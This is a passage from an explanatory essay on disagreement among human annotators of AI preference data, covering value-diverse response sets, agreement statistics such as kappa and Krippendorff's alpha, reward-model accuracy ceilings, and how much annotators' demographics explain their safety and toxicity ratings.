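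Even a dataset that keeps every label can miss disagreement, because annotators can choose only between the responses they see. Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others would want a secular one. If every response shown is secular, both groups may pick the same one, and the labels will show agreement.

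To find out how often this might happen, the researchers had the polling company YouGov recruit 15,000 adults, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for productivity tips or a funny wedding toast, and picked one of four responses. One was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 model. The researchers had selected the other three to express different values, with two at opposite ends of a dimension and one balanced between them.

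Seventy percent of the prompts used one of two dimensions that the political scientists Inglehart and Welzel found in the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as gender equality and taking part in public decisions. A choice scored 0 at the traditional or survival end, 0.5 if balanced, and 1 at the secular-rational or self-expression end. Each person's score on a dimension was the average of their choices. Scores varied widely among people within each of the five countries, but the countries were much alike.

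The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models and had GPT-4o score the answers against the balanced response. In English, nearly all the models scored on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Only 41% of the people scored at least as high as the lowest model score on each of the two dimensions.

The researchers excluded every choice of the default Llama response from this figure, so it doesn't mean that the other 59% disliked the models' answers. People picked that response 61% of the time in the United States and between 35% and 53% elsewhere, compared with the 25% expected from picking at random. The researchers excluded it because it usually leaned secular-rational or self-expressive, so people often had two options on that side and one on the other. That is a fair reason, but the exclusion removes much of the evidence that people liked an ordinary model's answer.

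It also leaves few choices per person. Each participant saw about 14 prompts on these two dimensions, so a typical American would have five or six scored choices across both. Someone who chose at random among the three remaining responses could easily get a fairly extreme score from so few choices. The models' scores average over all the prompts, so people would look more varied than models even if both groups were equally varied.

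The evidence about the response sets is stronger and doesn't depend on the survey. Developers commonly draw each candidate response independently, with some randomness in word choice. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues drew four responses this way, the set included at least one traditional response only 15% of the time and at least one survival response 30% of the time, on average across models. Adding more randomness did not reliably help, since a model can phrase the same values in many ways. These percentages rely on GPT-4o's scoring, which matched the researchers' labels in 80% to 91% of cases, depending on the language and dimension.

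### Asking for different responses

To address this, the researchers have one model write all four responses together and instruct it to represent diverse values. The model can then avoid repeating its earlier responses. The researchers call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes similar ones less likely to appear in the same set. Although the prompt named none of the four values, the share of sets with a traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival response rose from 30% to 53%.

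More varied sets also made it easier to teach a model a particular preference. In one test, GPT-4o took the place of the annotators and always chose the most traditional response. The researchers trained a small Llama model on these choices, ending with DPO, and had GPT-4o compare its answers with those of the original model. The trained model won 49% of the time, no better than chance, when the choices were among four independent draws from one model. It won 56% of the time when the responses came from 21 different models, and 81% when they came from the new method. Using more models helped only a little because their answers were so alike.

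Meta used the method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The instructions told annotators to rely only on their own opinions, an approach Röttger and colleagues call descriptive labelling. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. Zhang, Milli and colleagues call it the first preference dataset with such overlap between annotators. They overlook MultiPref, but ten labels give a much better picture of a split than MultiPref's four.

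A disagreement rate thus depends on the responses as well as the annotators. MultiPref's 39% might have been higher if its responses had differed more in their values. A developer who wants to discover what people disagree about needs responses written to differ. These will probably divide people more often than an assistant's normal responses do, so a developer who wants to know how often users would disagree about the current product needs the normal responses instead.

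### Inferred causes and English speakers

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' errors. They report that factors such as verbosity, complexity and unclear prompts influence more than 75% of the disagreements. Their examples make it hard to believe that all disagreement is noise, but their coding can't establish how much of it is noise.

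The researchers inferred the causes by reading the pairs, without asking the annotators to explain their choices. If Carl's misclick on the necklace pair had created a diverging preference, a coder would have seen one long response and one short one, and would reasonably have attributed the disagreement to verbosity. The ten causes don't include annotators' errors, such as slips or lapses of attention, or the design of the interface. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) includes both in a broader classification, which traces disagreement to the data, the task and the annotators.

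The coding also lacks a comparison group. The researchers coded only diverging pairs, so the results don't show whether differences in length are more common there than in pairs on which everybody agreed. If 40% of all pairs differed noticeably in length, a rate of 38% among diverging pairs would be little evidence that length causes disagreement.

The samples are also small. In a random sample of 100 pairs, a cause with a true share of 20% would usually come out between 12% and 28%. In a sample of 50, the range would be about 9% to 31%. The difference in errors between MultiPref (14%) and HelpSteer2 (24%) could be due to chance, but the absence of safety disputes from HelpSteer2 almost certainly isn't.

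Newer datasets let researchers check the inferred causes against the reasons annotators give. HelpSteer3-Preference asked annotators to justify each choice in a sentence or two, and Community Alignment includes written explanations for 44% of its comparisons. People don't always know why they prefer something, but an annotator's comment that a response is "too long" is better evidence about verbosity than a word count.

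All the annotators behind the 39% and 24% figures were fluent in English. HelpSteer2 used about 1,000 people, all based in the United States, and removed non-English prompts and most prompts containing code. MultiPref used about 200 people, and two of the four labels on each pair came from people with a graduate degree in a relevant field. These groups may disagree more or less than the public does, and about different things. Community Alignment covers a wider population, but its instructions were in English and its vendor screened for some knowledge of English, so it also leaves out people who speak only Hindi or Portuguese.

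## What do agreement statistics show, and what do they hide?

The share of diverging pairs grows with the number of annotators, so it is hard to compare across datasets. Most papers report an agreement statistic instead. If one person in ten prefers response B, two annotators chosen at random agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, however many people label each pair. Very different groups of annotators can produce the same figure, though developers often treat it as a measure of data quality.

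### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two annotators choose the same label. With more than two annotators, researchers usually average it over all pairs.

*Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, a 2008 survey of agreement measures by Artstein and Poesio, gives an example in which two annotators label 100 utterances as statements or requests for information. Both choose "statement" for 20 utterances and "request" for 50, so they agree 70% of the time. In total, one annotator labels 30 utterances as statements and the other labels 40.

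Some of this agreement would occur even if both had labelled at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here means the agreement we'd expect if each annotator kept their own label frequencies but ignored the utterances. That is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54, so

kappa = (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.35

The annotators achieved about a third of the agreement possible beyond chance. Fleiss' kappa, which Röttger and colleagues used for the Twitter posts in their study, works with more than two annotators and estimates chance agreement from everyone's pooled labels.

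Annotators who rate the strength of a preference can disagree by a little or a lot. Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a penalty that depends on its size:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average penalty observed) / (average penalty expected by chance)

With quadratic weights, the penalty for a disagreement is the squared distance between the two ratings. A disagreement between 0 and 4 therefore counts 16 times as much as one between 0 and 1.

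Krippendorff's alpha has the same form:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

The two annotators disagreed on 30 of the 100 utterances, so observed disagreement is 0.30. They gave 200 labels in total, 70 of them "statement" and 130 "request". Two labels drawn at random from this pool differ with probability 2 × 70 × 130 / (200 × 199) ≈ 0.457, so alpha is 1 − 0.30 / 0.457 ≈ 0.34. Krippendorff's guide, *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* (2021), says that alpha works with any number of annotators, any type of scale and incomplete data. Wang, Dong and colleagues chose weighted kappa over alpha for HelpSteer2 because its 1,000 annotators rarely labelled the same items. That reason is puzzling, because alpha doesn't require the annotators to label the same items.

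### When one label is rare

If 95% of labels fall into one category, two annotators who pick labels at random with those frequencies will agree 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time. An observed agreement of 90% therefore gives a kappa slightly below zero.

In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), annotators compared two actions by an AI agent, such as two draft emails, and marked whether each one leaked sensitive information or omitted something relevant. They agreed on 78.4% of the leak labels and 75.8% of the omission labels, but kappa was 0.558 for leaks and only 0.120 for omissions. Because annotators marked just 16.5% of responses as omitting something, they would have agreed on about 72% of the omission labels by chance.

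In a quality check in *PairPref* (2026), one annotator accepted all 200 items and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the items, but their kappa was 0. Neither annotator was guessing, but the sample had only one item that may have deserved rejection, so it can't show whether they would recognise such items.

Some researchers use a version of kappa called PABAK to avoid this effect. *Whose Norms?* (2026) reports a PABAK of 0.926 and raw agreement of 96.3%. But with two categories, PABAK is twice the raw agreement minus one, so it adds no information beyond raw agreement.

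The problem mostly doesn't affect preference labels. If a developer shuffles the order of the responses, annotators choose the left one about half the time. Without ties, chance agreement is then close to 50%, and kappa is roughly (2 × agreement) − 1. Agreement of 63% corresponds to a kappa of 0.26, and 77% to 0.54.

### Where the cut-offs come from

Many researchers regard a kappa or alpha of 0.8 as good and anything from 0.67 to 0.8 as tolerable. Reidsma and Carletta, in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, traced the argument for 0.8 to Krippendorff's 1980 book on content analysis, the systematic coding of texts and other media. Krippendorff had observed that correlations between two hand-coded variables tended to be insignificant when alpha was below 0.8. Carletta (1996), in *Assessing agreement on classification tasks*, recommended kappa to computational linguists, who adopted the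 cut-offs along with it.

Twelve years later, Carletta and Reidsma argued that the 0.8 kappa cutoff was irrelevant to machine learning. They simulated 3,000 examples whose true labels they knew, corrupted the labels, trained a neural network on 2,000 of the examples and tested it on the rest. When the errors were random, they had little effect on what the network learned, and its accuracy was higher against the true labels than against the corrupted ones. When the simulated annotator overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, so at low kappas its measured accuracy was higher than its real accuracy. If the true pattern was weak, this could happen even with a kappa above 0.8.

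They concluded that the pattern of disagreement matters more than the amount. A network trained on preference labels can likewise learn any systematic difference between annotators, even if the developer doesn't want it to.

### Two crowds with the same kappa

Imagine two large crowds of annotators who compare pairs of responses. A few people, chosen at random each time, judge each pair.

- In crowd A, everyone has the same taste, but each person picks the wrong response 20% of the time.
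- In crowd B, nobody makes mistakes. Eighty percent of people share one taste, and the other 20% have exactly the opposite taste.

In both crowds, the response that suits the common taste appears equally often on the left and on the right.

Two people in crowd A agree if both are right (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). Two people in crowd B agree if both have the common taste (0.64) or both have the rarer one (0.04). Either way, agreement is 68%. Chance agreement is 50%, so

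kappa = (0.68 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.36

More labels don't help tell the two crowds apart. With five annotators per pair, both crowds split 5–0 on 33% of pairs, 4–1 on 42% and 3–2 on 26%. A standard reward model would also learn the same score gap from either crowd.

The crowds look different once we ask the same people again or keep track of who gave each label.

| | Crowd A | Crowd B |
|---|---|---|
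| Agreement between two random annotators | 68% | 68% |
| Kappa | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Same person judging the same pair twice | 68% | 100% |
| Two particular people, over many pairs | About 68% for any two people | 100% for 68% of couples, 0% for the other 32% |

If a person in crowd A answers the same question twice, the answers match only when both are right or both are wrong, which again happens 68% of the time. People in crowd B always repeat their answers. Real annotators may not match either extreme. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) found that ten annotators repeated 68.0% of their choices after three days.

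The distinction affects what a developer should do. In crowd A, a majority vote among five people recovers the shared taste 94% of the time. In crowd B, the vote produces the same labels but discards a sincere preference held by one person in five. In Chew and colleagues' terms, all the disagreement in crowd A is temporary noise, while all of it in crowd B is stable difference between people.

Anonymous labels can't distinguish these crowds if each pair goes to a new random sample of people. If the same five people from crowd B judged every pair, the votes would split the same way each time, and that pattern would be visible even without names. Anthropic's public dataset doesn't separate labels by annotator, but Community Alignment does. Zhang, Milli and colleagues report a median of 67 comparisons per person, enough to examine how individuals and demographic groups differ.

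### Agreement in published preference data

Published agreement figures measure different things. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI paper, had annotators choose the best of four texts, so guessing would give 25% agreement. It acknowledged that the comparisons had no unambiguous ground truth and that people disagreed even when they tried to rate consistently. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used pairs of summaries and also measured how often the researchers agreed with one another.

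Later papers varied what they asked annotators and how they collected the labels. *Safe RLHF* (2023) compared separate judgments of helpfulness and safety with a single overall preference. *RMB* (2024) gave annotators a list of features to consider for each prompt. *HREF* (2024) collected four labels per pair and compared each annotator with the others. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) released direct comparisons that HelpSteer2's annotators had made alongside their scores. *TaP* (2025) allowed ties, *Omni-Reward* (2025) covered text, images and other media, and *SocialArena* (2026) had three people choose among four labels.

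| Year | Source | Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* | Researchers with annotators, best of four | 38% on sentiment, 46% on summaries |
| 2020 | *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Annotators with researchers | 77% |
| | | Researchers with each other | 73% |
| | | Annotators with each other | 72% |
| 2022 | Ouyang and colleagues | Annotators who produced the training data | 72.6% |
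| | | A separate group of annotators | 77.3% |
| 2022 | Bai and colleagues | Researchers with annotators | About 63% |
| 2023 | *Safe RLHF* | Helpfulness; safety | 69.0%; 66.5% |
| | | One overall preference | 61.7% |
| 2024 | *HREF* | Each annotator with the others | 67.0% |
| 2024 | *RMB* | Helpfulness; harmlessness | 70%; 86% |
| 2024 | Wang, Bukharin and colleagues | Raw labels; filtered labels | Weighted kappa 0.489; 0.878 |
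| 2025 | Zhang and colleagues | MultiPref, individual labels | Weighted kappa 0.268 |
| | | HelpSteer2, individual labels | Weighted kappa 0.389 |
| 2025 | Wang, Zeng and colleagues | HelpSteer3-Preference, filtered labels | Weighted kappa 0.890 |
| 2025 | *TaP* | Two responses or a tie | Nearly 80% |
| 2025 | *Omni-Reward* | A small group of PhD students | Alpha 0.701 |
| 2026 | *PrivacyAlign* | Actions by AI agents | 78.1%, kappa 0.606 |
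| 2026 | *SocialArena* | Three annotators, four labels | All three agree on 39.2% |

The figures mix percentages, kappas and different numbers of options, so any trend over time is hard to see. The *SocialArena* figure works out to about 57% agreement between any two annotators, compared with 25% for uniform guessing, so it is not as low as it looks.

Crowdworkers' carelessness can't explain all the disagreement. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the researchers who had defined the task agreed with each other only 73% of the time. Their agreement ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to 80% on the easiest, and reached about 95% when they discussed the cases first. Discussion can expose mistakes, but it can also lead people to adopt a colleague's taste.

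Agreement also depends on what annotators are asked. In *Safe RLHF*, annotators agreed least when they had to give one overall preference. People can agree on which response is more helpful and which is safer, yet disagree on whether helpfulness or safety matters more.

### How agreement gets high

Developers can raise agreement without making the labels more accurate. Röttger and colleagues raised it with detailed guidelines that asked annotators to apply a rule instead of giving an opinion. A uniform group of annotators, like the PhD students in *Omni-Reward*, may agree because they share tastes that the assistant's users don't. Agreement also rises when developers remove disputed samples, as *Omni-Reward* did with the 15% on which its annotators could not reach a consensus.

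The choice of items also affects agreement. *PrivacyAlign* used only pairs for which at least two of three AI judges had preferred the same response, which probably removed many close calls.

Discarding labels raises agreement the most. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.489 for the raw labels in HelpSteer2-Preference. Kappa rose to 0.843 when they applied HelpSteer2's filter, which allows at most two points between the three closest ratings, and to 0.878 when they also dropped pairs with an average rating near zero. The filter does improve agreement, as they say, but it would produce high agreement from almost any labels.

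Suppose three people rate each pair by rolling a die whose faces are the six possible ratings, −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3. Of the 216 possible combinations, 60 survive the two-point limit. Among these, weighted kappa is about 0.8, although nobody has read the responses. (The exact value is 0.83 if the step from −1 to 1 counts as two points and 0.76 if it counts as one.)

The real annotators clearly weren't guessing. Their raw kappa was well above zero, and the two-point limit removed only about 10% of their pairs, while it would remove 72% of the dice rolls. Both figures are good evidence of agreement, but the 0.843 after filtering is hardly evidence at all. The same caution applies to the 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference, which Wang, Zeng and colleagues attribute partly to a similar filter, as well as to strict recruitment and quality control.

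### Reliability and validity

Labels are reliable if repeating the labeling process gives similar results, and valid if they capture what the developer wants to measure. Artstein and Poesio stress that good agreement can't ensure validity, because two observers may share a prejudice and both be wrong. Bai and colleagues noticed that their annotators often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work. Two annotators who both reward a fake link agree, but their labels are poor evidence of which response is more honest. The AI annotators in *TaP* agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, perhaps partly because they had similar training.

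Artstein and Poesio also describe reliability as a prerequisite for validity. If annotators disagree, they reason, either some of them are wrong or the labelling scheme doesn't suit the data. This makes sense when labels are meant to capture one truth about each item, but not when they record personal preferences. Every label in crowd B validly records its annotator's preference, despite the kappa of 0.36. For such labels, the relevant form of reliability is whether the same person would give the same answer again.

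### A limit on measured accuracy

Developers usually test a reward model by checking how often it picks the same response as an annotator on held-out pairs. If a majority q of annotators favours one response, the model's best guess is that response, which matches a random annotator's label with probability q. For both crowds, no model can match more than 80% of single anonymous labels, even if it has perfectly learned the common taste.

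This ceiling is above the 68% agreement rate because the model can choose the popular response every time, while individual annotators don't. If a is the agreement rate on two-way choices, the ceiling lies somewhere between

a and (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

It is at the upper end if every pair divides people to the same degree, and at the lower end if people agree unanimously on some pairs and split evenly on the rest.

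OpenAI's training annotators agreed 72.6% of the time, which puts the ceiling on predicting a single annotator's label between 72.6% and 83.6%. Ouyang and colleagues divided their annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted 72.4% of labels from annotators in the training groups and 69.6% from the group left out. If the agreement rate applies to the same kinds of pairs, the 72.4% accuracy could be almost at the ceiling or as much as 11 points below it.

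For the same reason, an AI judge that agrees with people more often than they agree with each other isn't necessarily a better judge. In *HREF*, one setup with GPT-4 Turbo had an agreement rate of 67.4%, compared with 67.0% for humans.

The ceiling also depends on the model's inputs. If they include each annotator's identity, the model could reach 100% in crowd B by learning each annotator's taste, but it still couldn't exceed 80% in crowd A.

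Estimating the ceiling from a few labels can make it too high. When four people choose at random between two options, the larger side gets 69% of the votes on average, although no model could be expected to predict more than 50% of them. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) avoids this by splitting each item's annotators into two groups, one for estimating the ceiling and one for testing the model. If a model still beats the ceiling by a clear margin, the researchers suspect that the ceiling was set too low, test labels leaked or the methods didn't match before they consider superhuman performance.

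### Agreement as quality control

Measuring agreement is still an easy way to find some problems. An annotator who clicks at random agrees with anyone else only half the time, which lowers the average. Low agreement is also a useful warning when annotators are supposed to follow written guidelines.

The summarisation project gave each annotator some questions from a shared pool, showed annotators the cases where they disagreed, and dismissed the weakest performers. When three people judged the same pair, their majority choice matched the researchers' choice 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single label. This suggests the extra labels removed some noise, although a majority vote would also have raised agreement with the researchers in crowd B if they shared the more common taste.

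Wang, Bukharin and colleagues argue more broadly for clean data. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, reward models built on Llama 3 70B scored above 80% when trained on HelpSteer2, but no more than 60% when trained on Anthropic's dataset or either of two others. They attribute the gap to noisy labels, but the datasets also differ in their prompts and responses, so agreement alone can't explain it.

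Removing individual annotators because they disagree with others is harder to justify. In crowd B, a person with the common taste agrees with a random colleague 80% of the time, and a person with the rarer taste 20% of the time. Someone clicking at random would agree 50% of the time, so a score far below that over many pairs is good evidence that an annotator is paying attention. A developer who removed the lowest scorers first would remove everyone with the rarer taste before removing the random clicker.

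Filtering by agreement may also have little practical benefit. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, leaving out workers with poorer agreement did not help the reward model, and including low-confidence labels was better than omitting them. Bai and colleagues relied on spot checks of annotators' writing rather than selecting annotators by agreement.

### Alternatives to a single figure

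In a later book chapter, Artstein recommended using agreement studies to explore patterns in the data, not just to accept or reject a labelling scheme. A single coefficient can hide differences between easy and hard items, or between annotators. Calculating agreement separately for each type of prompt would show, for example, whether annotators disagree mainly about style or about safety.

Reidsma and Carletta suggested looking only at the items on which two annotators disagreed and testing whether their labels are still related. If one annotator regularly chooses "slightly better" where the other chooses "much better", the disagreement has a pattern. The test requires strength ratings, which most developers discard, and doesn't work on bare preference labels because with only two options, every disagreement pairs one option with the other.

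Chew and colleagues' model separates the sources of variation, but it can't isolate temporary noise unless some annotators judge the same items twice. A developer without repeat judgments can still publish every label with an anonymous annotator number, the kappa before filtering, and the share of items the filter removed.

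## How much does an annotator's background explain?

A developer who keeps an anonymous ID for each annotator can check whether stable differences between annotators are related to their age, gender, ethnicity or politics. Researchers have found that average ratings differ between several such groups, but knowing an annotator's group helps very little in predicting their label. Most of this research is about whether a text is toxic, offensive or unsafe, and background plausibly matters more for those judgments than for the necklace pair.

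### Safety ratings from a deliberately mixed group

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 people in the United States judge the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Annotators answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply, covering topics such as harm, bias and misinformation, and a single "yes" marked the conversation as unsafe. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of annotators in 12 groups, one for each combination of three age bands and four ethnic groups. They removed 19 annotators for poor work and kept 104.

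In one conversation, a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when the user returns. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) report in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* that 70% of the 23 Black annotators called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White annotators. The researchers picked this conversation as an illustration, so a gap this wide isn't typical. Even here, guessing "unsafe" for every Black annotator and "not unsafe" for every White annotator would be right for only 32 of the 48 people.

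Homan and colleagues also looked for demographic patterns in safety ratings across 1,340 conversations and 252 annotators from the United States and India. They used a multilevel model, which gives each annotator and each conversation a separate baseline, so that one very strict person doesn't make a whole group look strict. Neither ethnicity nor gender had a clear effect alone, but some combinations did. East Asian women had 53.5% lower odds than White men of rating a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were less likely than White annotators of either gender to rate one safe. The result for age is hard to interpret because older annotators gave fewer "safe" ratings according to the paper's text, but fewer "unsafe" ratings according to a figure caption.

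Demographics and the phase of data collection together explain about 28% of the variation in ratings, but adding them to a model that had only each annotator's baseline raised the total explained from 59% to 60%. Phase was associated with larger differences than any demographic factor, and the last phase used different conversations.

Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, asked a different question about the 350 conversations: do members of a group agree with one another more than they agree with everybody else? Their index is a ratio:

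group association = agreement within the group / agreement between the group and everyone else

The researchers measured the ratio's numerator with Krippendorff's alpha and its denominator with a version of alpha for two separate groups. A ratio of 1 means that group membership makes no difference. To see what values chance could produce, they repeatedly shuffled the demographic profiles among the annotators and recalculated the figures.

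| Group | Agreement within group | Agreement with others | Ratio | Significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.187 | 0.175 | 1.07 | No |
| Women | 0.160 | 0.175 | 0.92 | No |
| Latine annotators | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.14 | Yes |
| White men | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 | Yes |
| White women | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 | Yes |
| Asian women | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 | Yes |

No age band had a significant ratio either. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues conclude that developers who collect this kind of safety rating should prioritize variety in ethnicity and gender, and that variety in age may matter less. The advice is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. The sample had only nine White men and nine Asian women, and only the White men's ratio in the table remained significant after correcting for multiple tests. Their alpha of 0.22 also means that White men disagreed with one another about most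 of what divided the whole group.

The pattern changed with the task. In D3CODE, a dataset in which 4,309 people from 21 countries judged whether social media posts were offensive, age and region both mattered. People over 50 in China and culturally related countries had the highest ratio, 2.2. A ratio this high can still occur with very little agreement, since alpha was only 0.137 within the group and 0.061 with others.

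### What "18% less toxic" means

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more people than DICES but collected far fewer labels from each. Its 1,095 participants, in the United States and Germany, each rated the toxicity, helpfulness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and emotional awareness of five AI responses to prompts about gender. The responses came from a model without safety filtering, so that participants would see some bad ones.

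Ali and colleagues report that men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and that Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness than White participants did. These percentages are easy to misread because they come from an ordinal mixed model, which estimates the odds of giving a higher rather than a lower rating. The model also allows for differences between participants and between items. For this analysis, the researchers merged the five-point scale into three categories (disagree, neutral and agree).

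The model's odds ratio for men on toxicity is 0.821, so a man's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating are about 18% lower than a comparable woman's. Suppose a woman has a 40% chance of agreeing that a response is toxic. Her odds are 0.4 / 0.6 ≈ 0.67. For a comparable man, they are

0.67 × 0.821 ≈ 0.55

which corresponds to a probability of about 35%. The "18%" is thus a difference of five percentage points in this case. The odds ratio for Black participants on emotional awareness is 1.436. If a White participant has a 40% chance of agreeing that a response is emotionally aware, a comparable Black participant has a 49% chance.

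These differences are probably real, though the study tested many. Seven of the 70 demographic coefficients in the five models are significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce three or four on average. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction, a standard adjustment for multiple tests, would keep the results for men on toxicity and for Black participants on emotional awareness, but drop the two results for conservatives. Gender had no significant effect on helpfulness, sensitivity or emotional awareness, and country had none on any dimension. Participants aged 51 to 60 found responses less helpful than the youngest participants did, but those over 60 did not, so a general effect of age is doubtful.

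Agreement within each group was low. Before training models on the different groups' ratings, Ali and colleagues calculated Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity:

| Group | Alpha within the group |
|---|---|
| Women | 0.38 |
| Men | 0.38 |
| White participants | 0.35 |
| Black participants | 0.44 |
| Liberals | 0.39 |
| Conservatives | 0.33 |

An alpha of 0.38 means that pairs of women disagreed 62% as much as chance would predict. The women's average may differ from the men's, but women hold a range of views on any given response.

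### Attitudes and the text itself

Demographic categories may be proxies for beliefs that affect annotators' judgments more directly. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) asked people about their beliefs as well as their identities. Conservatives and people who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. Averaging over both kinds of post could easily hide the effect, since the two differences point in opposite directions.

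In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) tested such combinations on a much larger scale, using four datasets of offensive or hateful language. They modelled annotators' characteristics, hundreds of linguistic features of the texts, and interactions between the two. In two of the datasets, no annotator characteristic had a clear effect alone, but some interactions did. In one dataset, hateful words raised older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators', and in another, there were signs that women gave higher ratings to texts containing slurs related to prostitution.

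One of the two null results conflicts with an earlier analysis of the same data, by Pei and Jurgens, which had found differences by age, gender, ethnicity and education. Maurer and colleagues suspect that the earlier model found them because it had no separate baseline for each annotator. The dataset has 13,036 labels but only 262 annotators, or about 50 labels each. If a tenth of the variation comes from some people being consistently stricter than others, the variance of a group's average is larger than it would be with independent labels by a factor of

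1 + (50 − 1) × 0.1 = 5.9

The true margin of error is then about 2.4 times as wide (the square root of 5.9) as the one estimated by a model that ignores this. In such a model, ratings from a few strict women could look like a gender difference. Maurer and colleagues' method has the opposite bias, because it is designed to shrink small and uncertain effects towards zero. Their null results are therefore stronger evidence against large, consistent differences than against small ones.

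In a third dataset, the strongest predictors were whether the annotator was fine with seeing the comment and whether they thought it should be removed. Maurer and colleagues take this as evidence that attitudes towards specific items matter more than broad demographics. But these attitudes don't explain much, because someone who wants a comment removed has nearly answered the question of whether it is toxic. A person's general moral outlook, measured by how much they value protecting others from harm, is more informative. In D3CODE, the researchers randomly split the annotators in half, and this measure had a clear effect in both groups. Only about half of all the effects appeared in both groups, even though everyone had judged the same pool of texts under the same instructions.

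### How much variation demographics explain

*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the disagreement about the same text each demographic factor explains. No single factor explained more than 1.7% in DICES, 2.6% in POPQUORN (the dataset with 262 annotators) or 6.2% in D3CODE. Two people from the same group agreed only slightly more often than two people from different groups. The largest gap was 3.1 percentage points, and overall agreement was between 63% and 71%.

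These figures cover one factor at a time, so combinations such as ethnicity and gender could explain more. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites an analysis of eight datasets in which a longer list of attributes, including income, location and political leaning, still explained only a limited part of the variation between annotators.

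A demographic characteristic can have a large odds ratio and still explain little of the variation in labels. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) reports that differences between tweets accounted for 92% of the variation in sexism labels, which leaves 8% for demographics and everything else. Gender and age had no significant effect, but the odds of calling a tweet sexist were 5.5 times as high for Black annotators as for White annotators. If 50% of White annotators would call a tweet sexist, that ratio implies that 85% of Black annotators would, but if only 1% of White annotators would, the figure for Black annotators is about 5%. Even a large odds ratio therefore changes few labels if most tweets are clear-cut.

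### Predicting one person's label

In social science, the ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that a group's average describes its members. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested how much group averages help predict individuals' labels, using 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 people. They started with a model that had a separate output layer for each annotator, then added layers shared by everyone of the same gender, age band, education level or sexual orientation. As a control, they assigned people to groups at random.

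The real groups did no better than the random ones. The scores are macro F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives toxic and non-toxic labels equal weight. For men's labels, the model scored 68.0 with no groups, 67.7 with real gender groups and 67.6 with random ones. For women's labels, it scored 62.2, 62.3 and 62.4. None of the differences for any attribute was statistically significant. But this model was already trained on about 17 labels per person on average, so it may have learned from those whatever a person's group could have added.

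In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested a model's predictions both for annotators it had seen in training and for new ones. They trained Llama 3 8B on five tasks, including the DICES safety ratings, and gave it each annotator's demographics (age, gender, ethnicity and education), an ID number, or both. For annotators seen in training, demographics improved the predictions slightly, and the ID number improved them much more. Adding demographics to the ID number made no substantial difference. For new annotators, demographics gave a negligible improvement over the text alone.

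The small gain for familiar annotators came mostly from people whose combination of attributes was unique in the test data. There was no consistent gain for combinations that many people shared. The model had apparently used rare profiles to identify individual annotators and learn their habits. However, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues cite an experiment by Fleisig and colleagues in which demographics improved individual predictions and identification numbers made them worse, so the result may depend on the data and the model.

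### How a real group difference can predict so little

Suppose 500 people under 40 and 500 people over 40 choose between the two necklace responses, and 60% of the younger group and 40% of the older group prefer the short response. This 20-point gap is large, and its standard error is only about 3 points, so almost any repeat of the survey would find it again.

Now try to guess one person's choice. Without knowing their age, you would be right 50% of the time. If you guess "short" for everyone under 40 and "long" for everyone else, you will be right 60% of the time, and wrong about 400 of the 1,000 people. Two people from the same age group agree with probability

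0.6² + 0.4² = 52%

and two people from different groups agree with probability

2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48%

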